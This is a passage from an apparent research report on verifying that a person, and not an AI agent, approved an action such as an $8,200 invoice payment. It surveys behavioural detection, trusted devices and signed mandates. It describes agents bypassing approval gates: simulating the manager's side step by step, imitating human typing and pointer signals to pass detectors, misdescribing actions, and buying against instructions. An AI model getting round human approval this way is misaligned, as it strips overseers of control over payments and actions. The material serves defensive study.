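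The evidence from psychological tasks is encouraging, since models tuned to imitate people on one task mostly failed to imitate them on others. But the theory does not guarantee that a good question exists. A firm could ask the manager why a supplier's bank details had changed, but an agent with access to the firm's email might give a better answer than the manager. The firm would also have to keep changing its questions, as with the card games.

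A firm can also make imitation harder by not disclosing which features it measures, but secrecy is not a complete defense. Nilforushan and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not see the private logic of a website's defenses but could inspect the scripts the site sent to the browser and observe the site's responses. An imitation of human behavior as a whole may also reproduce features that its designer never considered. Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct, because a manager who is wrongly flagged cannot see why.

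Checking how signals vary together is more promising. Suppose people write short comments after short pauses half the time, and long comments after long pauses the other half. An imitator might match the share of short comments and the share of short pauses but choose the two independently, making all four combinations equally common. The TV would be 0 for comments alone and for pauses alone, but 0.5 for the pair. If an approver were equally likely to be a person or an imitator, a detector that checked both signals could be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% if it checked only one. Adding another signal cannot lower the best possible accuracy, as long as the firm keeps the original evidence.

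Experiments generally support this defense. The combined classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark were more robust than most single-feature rules, and in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), detection worked even against replayed human pointer movement. However, the agent in the November stress test imitated several signals together and passed. Nilforushan and colleagues still found differences between accepted sessions and human behavior, and suggest that defenders could use the timing between actions as a signal. A firm would first have to find such differences, and the next imitator might remove them.

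There is only weak evidence for defenders' hope that imitation will make agents too slow or worse at their tasks. In the social media apps that Zhu and colleagues tested, imitation did not consistently lower completion rates. Unmodified agents completed 48% of tasks, and three versions with imitation completed 45% to 67%. At an approval gate, an extra minute of waiting hardly matters, because the manager may take much longer than that to notice the request.

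The effort of imitating a person may matter more when nobody intends to deceive the firm. An agent that approves its own request to finish a task has no obvious reason to copy human typing or pointer movement. Behavioral evidence could therefore remain useful against a firm's own agents even if determined attackers learned to defeat it. But developers may make ordinary agents more humanlike for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues argue that agents will need to behave more like people because online platforms try to block them.

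## The case for trusted devices instead of behavioral evidence

A detector estimates whether a person or an agent made a click. Supporters of trusted devices think the payment service should instead release the $8,200 only when it receives something the agent could not have produced, such as a signature from the manager's phone. A trusted device is hardware outside the agent's control that can receive a person's approval and sign it. A service that relies on one doesn't need data on how people type, so imitating human typing doesn't help an agent.

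The idea has support in the authentication industry. The head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agent transactions need human authorization that others can verify cryptographically. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that proof of a person's presence must also link a deliberate approval to a specific action. The most detailed argument for both points is mathematical.

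### When every message passes through the agent's computer

Breckenridge and colleagues, whose wallet experiment showed agents completing the human approval step themselves, also built a formal model of an approval gate. Its three parties are a person, a computer that the agent fully controls, and an honest service. The person can reach the service only through the computer's screen and keyboard, and the agent can read, change, delay or drop everything that passes through the computer.

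In this model, an approval procedure should have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the procedure and the person approves a request, the service accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding:** the service accepts an approval only if the person saw that request and approved it.

Breckenridge and colleagues call a procedure with both properties "inalienable human-in-the-loop", because the agent cannot remove the human. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a service that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is approval-binding. Their Theorem 4 rules out having both when the only parties are the person, the agent's computer and the service.

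The proof shows how the agent can simulate the human's side. In the invoice example, it would go like this:

1. The agent's computer runs a copy of the steps the manager would follow in an honest approval.
2. When the service sends the request, the agent passes it to the copy and shows the manager nothing.
3. The agent makes the copy approve, and sends the copy's answer to the service.
4. The service receives exactly the messages it would receive from an honest approval, so completeness requires it to accept them.
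5. The manager never saw the request, so the procedure is not approval-binding.

The simulation includes the set-up, when the service learns how to recognize the manager's approvals. The theorem would therefore hold even if the manager could do cryptography in their head, because the agent could replace the manager's key with its own during set-up.

The theorem applies only when the manager and the service share no secret at the start, so it does not cover a password they agreed on earlier through a safe computer. Such a password would still give little protection in practice, because the agent could read it as the manager typed it and attach it to a different payment.

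The model also includes the content and order of messages but not how long anything takes, and the agent in it can copy the human's steps exactly. Theorem 4 therefore does not rule out detecting an agent by its response times or typing. Extending the theorem to timing requires the separate argument that the event stream also reaches the service through the agent's computer, so the agent can choose which events to send and when.

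In the proof, the agent has an exact copy of the manager's steps but not of the manager's timing. Experiments would have to measure how well it can imitate that timing.

### What the device has to do

Breckenridge and colleagues then added a trusted device to the model and found that having one is not always enough. Theorem 7 gives two conditions that are both necessary, and together sufficient:

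- **Between the person and the device:** the device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can send the device something the agent cannot forge.
- **Between the device and the service:** the service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

If the link to the person fails, the agent can pose as the manager to the device. If the link to the service fails, the agent can pose as the device to the service.

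One procedure that satisfies the conditions uses a code. The device shows the manager the payee, the $8,200 and a new random code. To approve the payment, the manager types the code into the ordinary computer, which passes it back to the device. The device signs the request only if the code is the one it showed for that request. The agent sees the code once the manager types it, but the code works only for the payment the manager has just approved. If the manager disagrees, they type nothing, so the agent never learns the code. In another procedure, the manager confirms the request on the device itself.

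The link to the service usually depends on a signing key, and the service needs to know that the key belongs to the device. Attestation provides signed evidence from the device's maker that the key was created inside that device. Without it, the agent could generate a key on the computer and present it as the manager's.

Even an attested key may not stay in the device. Many cryptocurrency wallets let the owner restore the keys from a list of recovery words, so a manager who wanted an agent to handle approvals could give it those words. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak guarantee, which assumes that the person does not try to delegate, from a strong one, which holds even if they do.

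Either guarantee would stop the firm's own agent, or a thief who had only the manager's password, from approving the invoice. The strong guarantee would also stop the manager from handing approvals to an assistant. It would give the firm a signature it could show to others, and the manager could not plausibly claim later that an agent had hijacked the approval.

### From emailed codes to hardware wallets

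Most of the methods that firms use today fail at least one of the conditions. The table follows Breckenridge and colleagues' classification.

| Method | Link between person and device | Link between device and service | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | Fails: an agent with access to the messages can read the code | Fails: there is no key in a device | None |
| App that generates six-digit codes | Fails: the app never shows the request | Fails: the secret behind the codes can be copied | None |
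| Security key without a screen | Fails: the computer describes the request | Holds | None |
| Push-approval app (Duo Mobile) | Holds, if the app works as assumed | Fails: the service gets no evidence that the key is in the phone | None |
| Hardware wallet, key recoverable by the owner | Holds | Holds only if the owner does not share the key | Weak |
| Hardware wallet, key locked inside | Holds | Holds | Strong |
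| Countersign, an app with an attested phone key | Holds | Holds | Strong |

The security key is the least obvious failure. It stores passkeys, which are signing keys for logging in to websites. A passkey is much safer than an emailed code, and the security key's maker can attest that the passkey never leaves the hardware. But a security key without a screen cannot show the manager what it is about to sign. The agent could tell the manager that a tap will confirm a login while asking the key to approve the $8,200. The tap would be evidence that somebody agreed to something, but not that they agreed to the $8,200.

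Duo comes closer to the strong guarantee. Its app can show an action and require a fingerprint, but the service receives only an "allow" or "deny" from Duo. Duo's Android app could provide the guarantee if Duo checked the phone's attestation, refused keys without one and reported everything honestly, but the service would have to trust Duo to do all of this.

Hardware wallets do better because they have their own screens and buttons. The same Ledger wallet can provide either guarantee, depending on whether the signing key can leave the device. Ledger's existing apps don't provide the strong guarantee, which would require an app written for the purpose. Apart from their own prototype, Breckenridge and colleagues found only three standalone devices that qualified: two types of Ledger wallet and the Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen, which banks and firms issue to their customers.

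Proof that an approver is a real person does not solve the problem either. World, a company that scans people's irises to confirm they are unique humans, publishes software for approving agents' actions. In the published version, the agent writes the description the person sees, and the software does not check that the proof it gets back is for the requested action. Breckenridge and colleagues conclude that World's app provides neither guarantee, although a proposed change could let it provide the strong one for some actions.

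### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that an ordinary phone can serve as the trusted device. The manager enrolls the phone once. The phone's secure hardware, a protected part separate from the main operating system, creates a signing key that cannot leave that hardware. The app then sends the service the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, along with an attestation from Google or Apple that a genuine copy of Countersign controls the signing key.

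An approval then takes four steps:

1. The service sends the text of the request to the phone.
2. The app shows the text on its own screen.
3. If the manager agrees, they use the fingerprint or face sensor.
4. The phone signs exactly the text that the app displayed, and the service checks the signature before it pays.

Countersign uses a sensor because software can fake a tap. Accessibility features let one phone app press buttons in another, and agents that operate phones often use these features. The sensor sends its reading to the secure hardware, where other apps cannot fake it.

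The guarantee is weaker on an iPhone than on an Android phone. Google can report whether a phone's operating system has been modified, but Apple's attestation does not include this information. Android's secure hardware also requires a fingerprint or face scan for every signature, whereas on an iPhone the service has to trust that the app has set up this requirement.

On both Android phones and iPhones, the operating system draws the approval screen, so an agent that took over the operating system could show the manager one payment while the phone signed another. Attestation reduces this risk but describes the phone only at a particular moment. On Android, Countersign requests a new check with every approval, though that check can miss an attack that happened after the phone last restarted. On an iPhone, the service may not detect an attack that happens after enrollment.

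Countersign also requires that the enrolled phone belong to the manager, which the model assumes. A firm could enroll the phone in person, or before there is any agent on the manager's computer. If the agent controls the enrollment session, the firm may end up with strong evidence that approvals came from the enrolled phone, even though that phone isn't the manager's.

### Approving the exact action

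A secure signature is useful only if it covers the action that the service later carries out. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that an approval protects an action only if it meets two conditions: taking over the agent is not enough to produce the approval, and the approval "commits to exactly the action that executes". European rules for remote payments already contain a version of the second condition. They tie the payer's code to the amount and payee on the screen, and changing either one makes the code invalid.

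Kodathala and colleagues built an approval system that meets both parts if the phone is safe. For the invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The agent sends its payment request to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach.
2. The gateway stores every detail in a fixed format and calculates a digest, a short string that would change if any detail changed.
3. The manager's phone opens a page from the gateway that lists the details. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
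4. If the manager approves, a passkey on the phone signs a message containing the digest and a number for this approval.
5. The gateway carries out the stored request once. If the agent returns with a different amount or payee, the gateway refuses.

This design was compared with versions that each left out one protection. The approvers in the table are simple programs with assumed error rates, so the figures do not show how often people would fall for the attacks.

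| Attack or weakness | Attacks that succeed without the protection | Attacks that succeed with the full design |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the action after approval | 100% | 0% |
| The agent lies about the action | 54% | 3% |
| The approver sees only the payee and the amount | 20% | 6% |
| The agent sends requests until one gets through | 100% | 45% to 60% |

The first row is the most reliable result because it hardly depends on the approver. An approval that does not name an action can be used for any action, and a signature over the action's details prevents this. The second row depends on someone reading the gateway's list. When the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation instead, 54% of the attacks succeeded even with the full design. Removing the explanation from the page cut that to 5%.

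Some firms already let a language model approve an agent's actions, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models as approvers. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved when they saw only the agent's description but refused when they saw the gateway's list. Across 23 such attacks, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the list.

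The models also refused more harmless requests when they read the list (16%) than when they read the agent's description (none). Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholders such as "report placeholder" instead of real text. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. A firm can still expect some extra refusals, because a fuller list gives an approver more to question.

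The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted confirmation page on the agent's own computer worked as well as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. This is consistent with Theorem 4, which assumes the agent can take over the computer's display, because the experiments never let it do so. A firm may therefore get most of the benefit without a second device if it is confident that its agent cannot control the approval screen, though after the wallet experiment it would need some justification for that confidence.

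The design may also offer less protection than Countersign against a manager who delegates approvals to an agent. In the experiments, software simulated the phone's passkey, and the gateway accepted its signatures. A manager could presumably enroll similar software for an agent unless the gateway also required attestation.

Many tools for building agents lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten and, for eight of them, could measure whether an approval was tied to the action. In four of those eight, someone could change the action after the approval. None of the tools produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. Developers can add the missing checks, but a pause labeled "human approval" doesn't guarantee that they have.

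### Agents that identify themselves

Some companies want agents to identify themselves so that services do not have to infer what they are. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the current difficulty as a problem of intermediaries, in which an agent acts for a person and the website can no longer observe that person.

The main technical proposal is Web Bot Auth. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), describes a system in which an agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent's software signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the address. A website can then fetch the public key and check that the request came from someone who holds the private key.

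To help catch its own agent, a firm could have the agent's software sign every request automatically. The payment service could then reject any approval with that signature. An agent that approved its own invoice just to finish a task might well leave the signature in place.

A missing signature proves little, because the manager's browser does not sign its requests either. Meunier and Major leave the decision to sign to the client and write that the protocol is for honest clients that want to be recognized. The protocol does not authenticate people or establish what they have delegated. The simplest valid signature covers only the website's name, so someone who intercepted it could reuse it for a different request on the same site until it expired. An agent has to add more fields for its signature to cover the amount of a payment.

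Agents still sign their requests inconsistently. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta's Muse agent began signing requests around October 12, but that few of its requests carried a signature. Other agents work inside the customer's own browser or app. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that a service may be unable to distinguish these agents from the customer. Loosemore advises services to check the evidence when an agent provides it and, in every case, to protect important actions with spending caps and a new confirmation from the person.

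Payment mandates go further because they record what the person authorized. AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. The shopping agent fills in the details and has the user sign them through a "trusted surface", a screen that the agent is not supposed to control. A user can also sign a mandate in advance that lets an agent buy something later within set limits. When Kodathala and colleagues attacked AP2's reference software, its checks on the signed details held. Its sample approval page was weaker. The page showed a name chosen by the merchant, but the signature covered the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same.

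A mandate can also connect records that are of little use separately. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the AI company has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate without showing that the purchase broke the instruction. The agent may have used a permission that the customer gave weeks earlier, which the shop had no reason to reject. A signed mandate stating the task and its limits would let the shop check whether the purchase is allowed before selling.

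PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a card-payment standards body, is developing a similar way for merchants and banks to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do.

None of this works against an agent that doesn't identify itself. If the payment service accepts both signed mandates and ordinary clicks from the manager's account, an agent can skip the mandate and click. The service can prevent this only by refusing every large payment that lacks a signature from a trusted device. A click alone then does not release the money, whether or not the agent identifies itself.

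### Cost, lost phones and machines that press buttons

The software for a trusted device can be small. Countersign's core logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app, not counting the user interface and other routine parts. It also runs on phones that people already own. The manager's time may be the larger burden. If picking up the phone and using the sensor added five seconds to each of 20 requests a day, it would take about eight minutes a week, compared with 75 minutes for a short psychological task on every request. Reading the request properly would take longer, but an approver is supposed to do that anyway.

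The firm also has to change the service that releases the money. This is straightforward if the firm runs its own payment system, but harder if it uses a bank that accepts only emailed codes. A trusted device cannot help if the agent can change the service's records or rules. Breckenridge and colleagues identify this as the main open problem for large firms and for AI companies, where an agent may run on the same systems that are supposed to oversee it. The firm would first have to move the service to a system the agent cannot change.

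A more serious objection is that this approach depends on device makers. Countersign's evidence comes from Google or Apple, and if their servers are unavailable, nobody can enroll a phone. Every Android approval also includes a new check from Google, so a Google outage could probably delay those approvals too. A hardware wallet needs its maker's evidence only at set-up, but the firm has to buy and distribute the devices.

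Makers can also withdraw useful features. Android's Protected Confirmation used secure hardware to display a request and sign it together with a record of what was on the screen. It would have removed Countersign's dependence on the operating system, but Android's developers deprecated it because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain. A firm that builds its approvals around a phone feature risks losing that feature in the same way.

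The strong guarantee requires that the manager cannot copy the key, so a manager who loses the phone has no backup of the key. Countersign does not yet have a recovery procedure, and Breckenridge and colleagues note that any such procedure would have to repeat something like the original enrollment. If the firm instead lets the manager register a new phone with an emailed code, which is more convenient, an agent that can read the manager's email could register its own phone. If the service does not check attestation, the agent could also register software that poses as a phone. The agent's approvals would then carry valid signatures. A firm can avoid this by replacing phones in person or by enrolling a spare in advance.

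Small screens are less of a problem for invoices than for longer documents, because the payee, bank account, amount and invoice number fit on most phones. Kodathala and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out details is risky. An agent can also try to push important details off the screen by filling a field with thousands of invisible characters. Kodathala and colleagues' page replaces such characters with a visible warning.

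A 40-page contract is harder to confirm on a phone. The phone could display the contract's cryptographic digest, but nobody can tell from a digest what the contract says. The manager would have to read the contract on the agent's computer, where the agent could alter the text. A summary written by someone the firm trusts might help, but the signature would show only that the manager approved the summary. The formal model leaves out how a service words its requests and whether people understand them. It also can't establish whether a manager who confirms on a trusted device has paid any attention.

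Finally, a machine can press a button. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent cannot touch the device, but they accept that a determined person could get around this by attaching sensors or a mechanical finger. Such a machine would work better on a device that needs only a press than on Countersign, which requires a fingerprint or a face. A manager would also have difficulty explaining who set up a machine on their desk to press the button, whereas they could plausibly claim that an agent got into a mailbox.

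## Does detection recognize the AI or the software that drives it?

When the firm's agent approves the $8,200 invoice, the language model decides to click and a separate program carries out the click. Either can leave traces. A software artifact is a trace of the program, so a script with no AI would leave the same trace if it used the same program. Model behavior is a trace of the model's decisions, such as which fields it opens first, and it should still appear if a different program is used.

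Traces of either the AI or the software that drives it suggest that no person clicked, so the distinction hardly matters when judging a single approval. But it affects how long a detector will keep working, because one that depends on traces of the automation software might fail as soon as a developer replaces that software.

### Claude sessions, CAPTCHA solvers and simulated bots

The most direct evidence comes from *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, a July 2026 study by researchers in Munich. Its human data came from a public dataset of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse. The researchers simulated 5,000 sessions by conventional bots, some crude and some designed to overlap with human behavior. They also recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude did web tasks such as filling in forms and logging in. Claude controlled the browser through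 Playwright, a widely used browser automation program.

Most bot detectors have two classes, human and bot. The researchers trained four detectors of this kind on the people and the simulated bots, then tested them on the Claude sessions. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agents as human, and a more elaborate one classified 34.5% as human. Of the two detectors built from decision trees, one classified 30.0% as human and the other none.

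The researchers then added a third class for AI agents and trained new detectors with some of the Claude sessions as examples. In 30 runs, these detectors missed no agents and never labeled a person as an agent. However, they labeled 0.7% to 1.5% of people as conventional bots, which an approval gate would have to count as false positives.

The paper attributes the original failures to the two-class design, but the comparison also changed the training data. Only the three-class detectors were trained on data from AI agents. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data labeled them as bots. It couldn't separate them from other bots, which matters to a shop that wants to admit shopping agents and block scrapers. An approval gate has to refuse both, so a firm needs agent examples in its training data more than a third class.

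The three-class detectors also caught agents that imitated human mouse use. The researchers tested unmodified agents and four increasingly realistic imitations, the last of which replayed recorded human movements. Recall was 100% at every level. Most of the unmodified sessions had also been in the training data, so the 1,274 imitation sessions are the better test. The detectors missed none of these, so the true miss rate for these imitations is probably below 0.3%, if the sessions are independent.

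### Missing events and missing pauses

Playwright clicks and scrolls by sending commands to the browser, so the page receives few or no mouse-movement events and no wheel events. The Munich researchers report that replaying a human movement changed the pointer's path, but the clicks and scrolling still came from commands, so the gaps in the event stream remained. They conclude that their detector identifies "automation pipelines" and not the way an agent thinks.

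This explanation is hard to reconcile with their account of the two-class detector that caught every agent. They call its success coincidental because it relied on missing scroll and pointer events, but they attribute the three-class design's success to much the same missing events.

The researchers had expected an agent's rhythm of pauses and bursts to be useful, so they included four measures of it among their 17 main features:

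- how much the gaps between actions varied
- the share of gaps longer than a second
- the share shorter than a second
- the time before the first action

To find out how few features a detector needs, the researchers tested all 9,401 combinations of up to five features. They also started from the full set and removed features one at a time, as long as the detector still caught every agent.

Two features were enough to catch every agent without flagging anyone else. One successful pair was the rate of pointer events and the variability of click durations. Another was the rate of pointer events and the share of clicks that followed a sudden pointer jump. Neither pair includes a measure of pauses. Only one feature caught every agent on its own, and it did so by flagging every session. The detectors may have used more than two features, because it is unclear from the paper whether they also had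 access to seven yes-or-no features, such as whether a session contained any typing.

The loss of the pause features is weaker evidence than it seems. The missing events already gave the detector a perfect score, so almost any other feature was expendable. The researchers also required perfect recall on the replay sessions. They had worked out the agent's actions for those sessions in advance, which removed the model's pauses and put any feature that measured them at a disadvantage. The result shows that this detector didn't need pauses, but testing whether pauses alone separate people from agents would require training a detector only on pauses.

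### How far the Munich result reaches

The human data is the weakest part of the study. Someone solving a CAPTCHA moves the mouse almost constantly, but a manager may read an invoice for 50 seconds and then make one short movement. The manager's rate of pointer events could be closer to an agent's than to a CAPTCHA solver's, and both successful pairs include this rate.

The researchers checked whether the difference in tasks explained their result by removing typing, scrolling and pauses from the features. The detectors still identified every agent. But the researchers kept the rate of pointer events, which also depends on how the data was recorded. The CAPTCHA dataset stores the pointer's position at regular intervals, and the researchers reconstructed events from those samples. For the agents, they logged the events that the page received. The detectors may therefore be distinguishing people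 from agents partly by how their data was recorded, and replaying human movements through the agents' set-up would not reveal this.

The simulated bots are less of a problem for the main result, because the people and the agents were both real. But the share of people mislabeled as bots depends on how the researchers designed the simulation.

All the agent sessions used Claude and Playwright. The researchers expect the same gaps with other programs that control the browser through the same channel. They also expect that agents whose input reaches the browser through the operating system would probably evade their detector. Because they tested only one model through one program, they can't separate Claude's contribution from Playwright's in the data. The gaps are attributed to the software because of how Playwright is known to work and because imitation didn't hide them.

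### Rereading the other evidence

Other studies varied the model or the software, which makes it possible to sort many of the reported differences, at least provisionally.

| Reported difference from people | Most likely source | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keys pressed a few milliseconds apart, or text entered all at once | Software | The agent's code determines how it enters text |
| No pointer path before a click | Software | The program sends a click command |
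| Scrolling in sudden jumps | Mostly software | The pattern seems to depend on whether the agent receives the page's code or screenshots |
| Unusual network and browser properties | Software and its computer | They appear before the agent does anything |
| Poor performance on tasks with moving images | Mostly software | The agents received still screenshots |
| Patterns of choice in card games | Model | Models differed when they used the same software |
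| Pauses between actions | Unclear | The model, software, servers and instructions all affect them |

The typing results are the easiest to trace. In the two open-source agents whose code Wang and colleagues inspected, the code sets the gap between keys, so the gap doesn't depend on the language model. Skyvern's code sets 10 ms, and the page recorded 9.5 ms. Browser Use's code sets 18 ms, but the page recorded 5.3 ms, probably because the browser held some events back and processed them together.

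In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) distinguished six agents from people without analyzing their behavior. They used only properties of the network connection, the web request and the browser. Tools meant to hide the agents often made them easier to detect. The human baseline came from the researchers' own computers, so it is weak evidence of how often such a detector would flag other people.

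In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, through three agent programs, 30 times each. Their classifier used network and behavioral features to distinguish the three from one another, from people and from the other visitors they tested, with 100% accuracy. Because the model was the same, the differences between the three must come from the programs or the computers they ran on.

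Some of those differences could be mistaken for differences in how AI models think. Skyvern skipped the last of the assigned pages in all 30 runs, while the other two programs did not show this pattern. Kang and colleagues suggest that Skyvern lists the pages before it starts, while the others decide step by step. All three programs ran the same model, so a pattern in an agent's choices does not necessarily come from its model.

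The opposite comparison keeps the software fixed and changes the model. In an additional experiment, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six models through two automation programs, Midscene.js and Browser Use, and trained classifiers to identify the model. These are the F1 scores for questions about Wikipedia, where guessing would score about 0.17.

| Training data | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
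|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The scores of 0.80 and 0.81 show that models leave traces of their own, because all six ran in the same program. But the classifier could not recognize those traces in a program absent from its training data. Midscene.js gives the model only screenshots, while Browser Use adds text from the page's code, so a model may have made different decisions in the two programs as well as producing different events.

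Training on both programs restored most of the accuracy, which helps a firm that knows which programs its own agents use. The classifier had to choose among six AIs, which is harder in one respect than detecting an agent. A detector might find something that all agents share and people lack, but the study couldn't test this because it included no people.

The best evidence that detection can recognize the model's own behavior comes from the Process Turing Test. The three commercial models in Rmus and colleagues' study all acted through the same Playwright layer, but some made card choices much more like people's than others did. Missing mouse events can't explain these differences, or why tuning text-only models on human data made their choices more human.

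The software that drives an agent could affect a few of the features in that study, such as how precisely someone clicked a target or where they moved the pointer while planning. Rmus and colleagues also suspect that the agents did poorly on tasks with moving images because they received separate screenshots rather than video. An agent that received video might do well on those tasks without thinking any more like a person.

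Pauses are the hardest signal to attribute to either the model or the automation program. Of the six agents in Kang and colleagues' study, AutoGen had the longest average gaps between events, even though it ran the same model as Skyvern and Browser Use. Kang and colleagues suspect that this is because AutoGen calls the model for every action. But when the automation program is fixed, pauses carry information about the model. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' test with different serving software, a classifier trained on timing alone still scored 0.80 to 0.85 at telling three models apart, where guessing would score about 0.33.

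An agent's instructions also affect detection. In another of their experiments, telling agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure cut a classifier's score from 0.92 to 0.44, although the models and the automation program were unchanged. Retraining the classifier raised its score to 0.96. Even behavior that comes from the model may therefore change when somebody rewrites the agent's instructions. In Nilforushan and colleagues' stress test, a web agent passed every check by imitating several signals together, which suggests that the checks did not recognize the model.

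### An experiment that would separate the two

A direct test would separately vary who makes the decisions and who operates the page. Some participants would make their own decisions but have a program do the clicking, while others would carry out an AI's decisions with their own mouse. If a detector flagged only the first group, that would suggest it relies on traces of the software, whereas flagging only the second would suggest it relies on traces of the AI's decisions.

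| | A person operates the mouse | Software operates the page |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | No flag | Flag if the detector recognizes software |
| **An AI decides** | Flag if the detector recognizes the model | Flag in either case |

The experiment would also need to run each of several models through several input routes, including browser automation, a browser extension and the operating system. People would do the same tasks on the same approval page, and one script would record both the people and the models. The researchers would train a detector on all routes except one, test it on the remaining route, and repeat this for each route. They would then do the same with the models.

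Suppose a detector is set to wrongly flag 1% of people, and it catches 90% of agents driven by familiar software. If it still caught 90% of agents driven by unfamiliar software, it would have learned something that does not depend on a particular program. If it caught only about 1%, it would be flagging agents no more often than people, and its earlier success would have come from the software. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because two programs can share code.

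Measuring the false positive rate requires more human participants than most of these studies had. Even with no false alarms, it takes about 300 people to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The participants should include people who don't use a mouse, and none of the participants' sessions should be in the detector's training data.

Each existing study has part of this design. The Munich researchers tested people and agents but used only one route, and Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two programs but no people. Kang and colleagues came closest. They tested people on the same tasks and ran one model in three programs, but they trained their classifier on data from every program.

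A firm could run a smaller version of this test on its own approval page with the agents it already uses. This would show how well its detector works across those programs, but not how well it works on a program that a thief or a manager's private assistant might use. The firm should also repeat the test whenever it updates its automation software, because the detector may no longer recognize the same model after the update.

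## How much can be learned from a single approval?

The manager's account spent 21 seconds on the approval page and clicked once. Most published detectors used data from whole sessions with many clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, and some achieved near-perfect scores. But many approvals provide very little behavior to analyze, whether a detector is meant to recognize the AI or the software that drives it.

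### What each channel records

How much a service can observe depends on how the approver answers.

| How the approver answers | What the service can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several minutes of work on a web page | An event stream with many actions | Anything outside the page |
| One click on a web page | When the page appeared, when the click came, how long the button was down, perhaps one pointer path | Typing, scrolling, gaps between actions |
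| One tap in a phone app | When the app showed the request, when and where the tap landed | Any pointer path |
| A button in a chat app | The account and the time | When the approver read the message |
| A reply by chat or email | The account, the time and the words | When the approver read the message, and every keystroke |

A session detector can't compute many of its features from a single click. At least eight of the 17 main features in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* describe typing, scrolling, or the gaps and differences between several actions. One of these eight is the variability of click durations, which together with the rate of pointer events forms one of the two-feature pairs that caught every agent. When the researchers used only the rate of pointer events, the detector caught 70% of the unmodified agents.

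Missing measurements can also make people and agents look alike. Wang and colleagues assigned −1 to every feature they could not compute. If a manager clicked once and did nothing else, their typing and scrolling features would all be −1, as would those of an agent that only clicked. Most of Akamai's false positives were people making similarly short visits.

Wang and colleagues tested windows as short as five seconds, but each window began at the visitor's first action. A manager who reads for 18 seconds before touching the mouse would leave only three seconds of behavior in a 21-second visit. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier was already weak with ten events, and an approval may contain just two or three.

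A firm can design its page to learn more from each visit. In one test by Kang and colleagues, a button appeared only while the pointer hovered over a panel, and just two of six agents clicked it. But phones have no pointer, and some people can't use a mouse, so hiding the "approve" button this way would lock out some of the firm's own approvers.

Agents are hardest to detect when approvals come by email. The service knows when it sent the request and when the reply arrived, but most of the time in between is waiting. If a person takes 8 seconds to deal with a request and an agent takes 12, but both first leave the message unread for ten minutes, their total times differ by less than 1%.

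### Ten AI approvals among 10,000

Suppose a firm had a detector that worked on single approvals, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that AI agents gave 10 of the firm's 10,000 approvals in a year. The detector would catch 9.5 of those 10 on average. It would also flag 1% of the 9,990 human approvals, or about 100. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 109 flags would be correct.

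*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on a computer network. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is before testing for it. The paper's example is a small network with a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even software that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

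Better recall would hardly make a flag more reliable. Even if the firm's detector caught all 10 AI approvals, only about one flag in eleven would be correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, the firm would need to test the detector on about 30,000 independent human approvals without a single false alarm.

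Reviewers also learn from the flags they receive. One whose last ten flags all turned out to be the real manager may not check the eleventh carefully. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships suggested that operators would stop trusting a device that was wrong half the time. Burglars have long exploited a similar effect by trying to get past alarms during working hours, when staff are used to false ones.

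### Adding up an account's history

One approval is weak evidence, but the same account may give hundreds. The standard way to combine their evidence is the sequential probability ratio test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester checks after each approval whether the evidence is strong enough to stop, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

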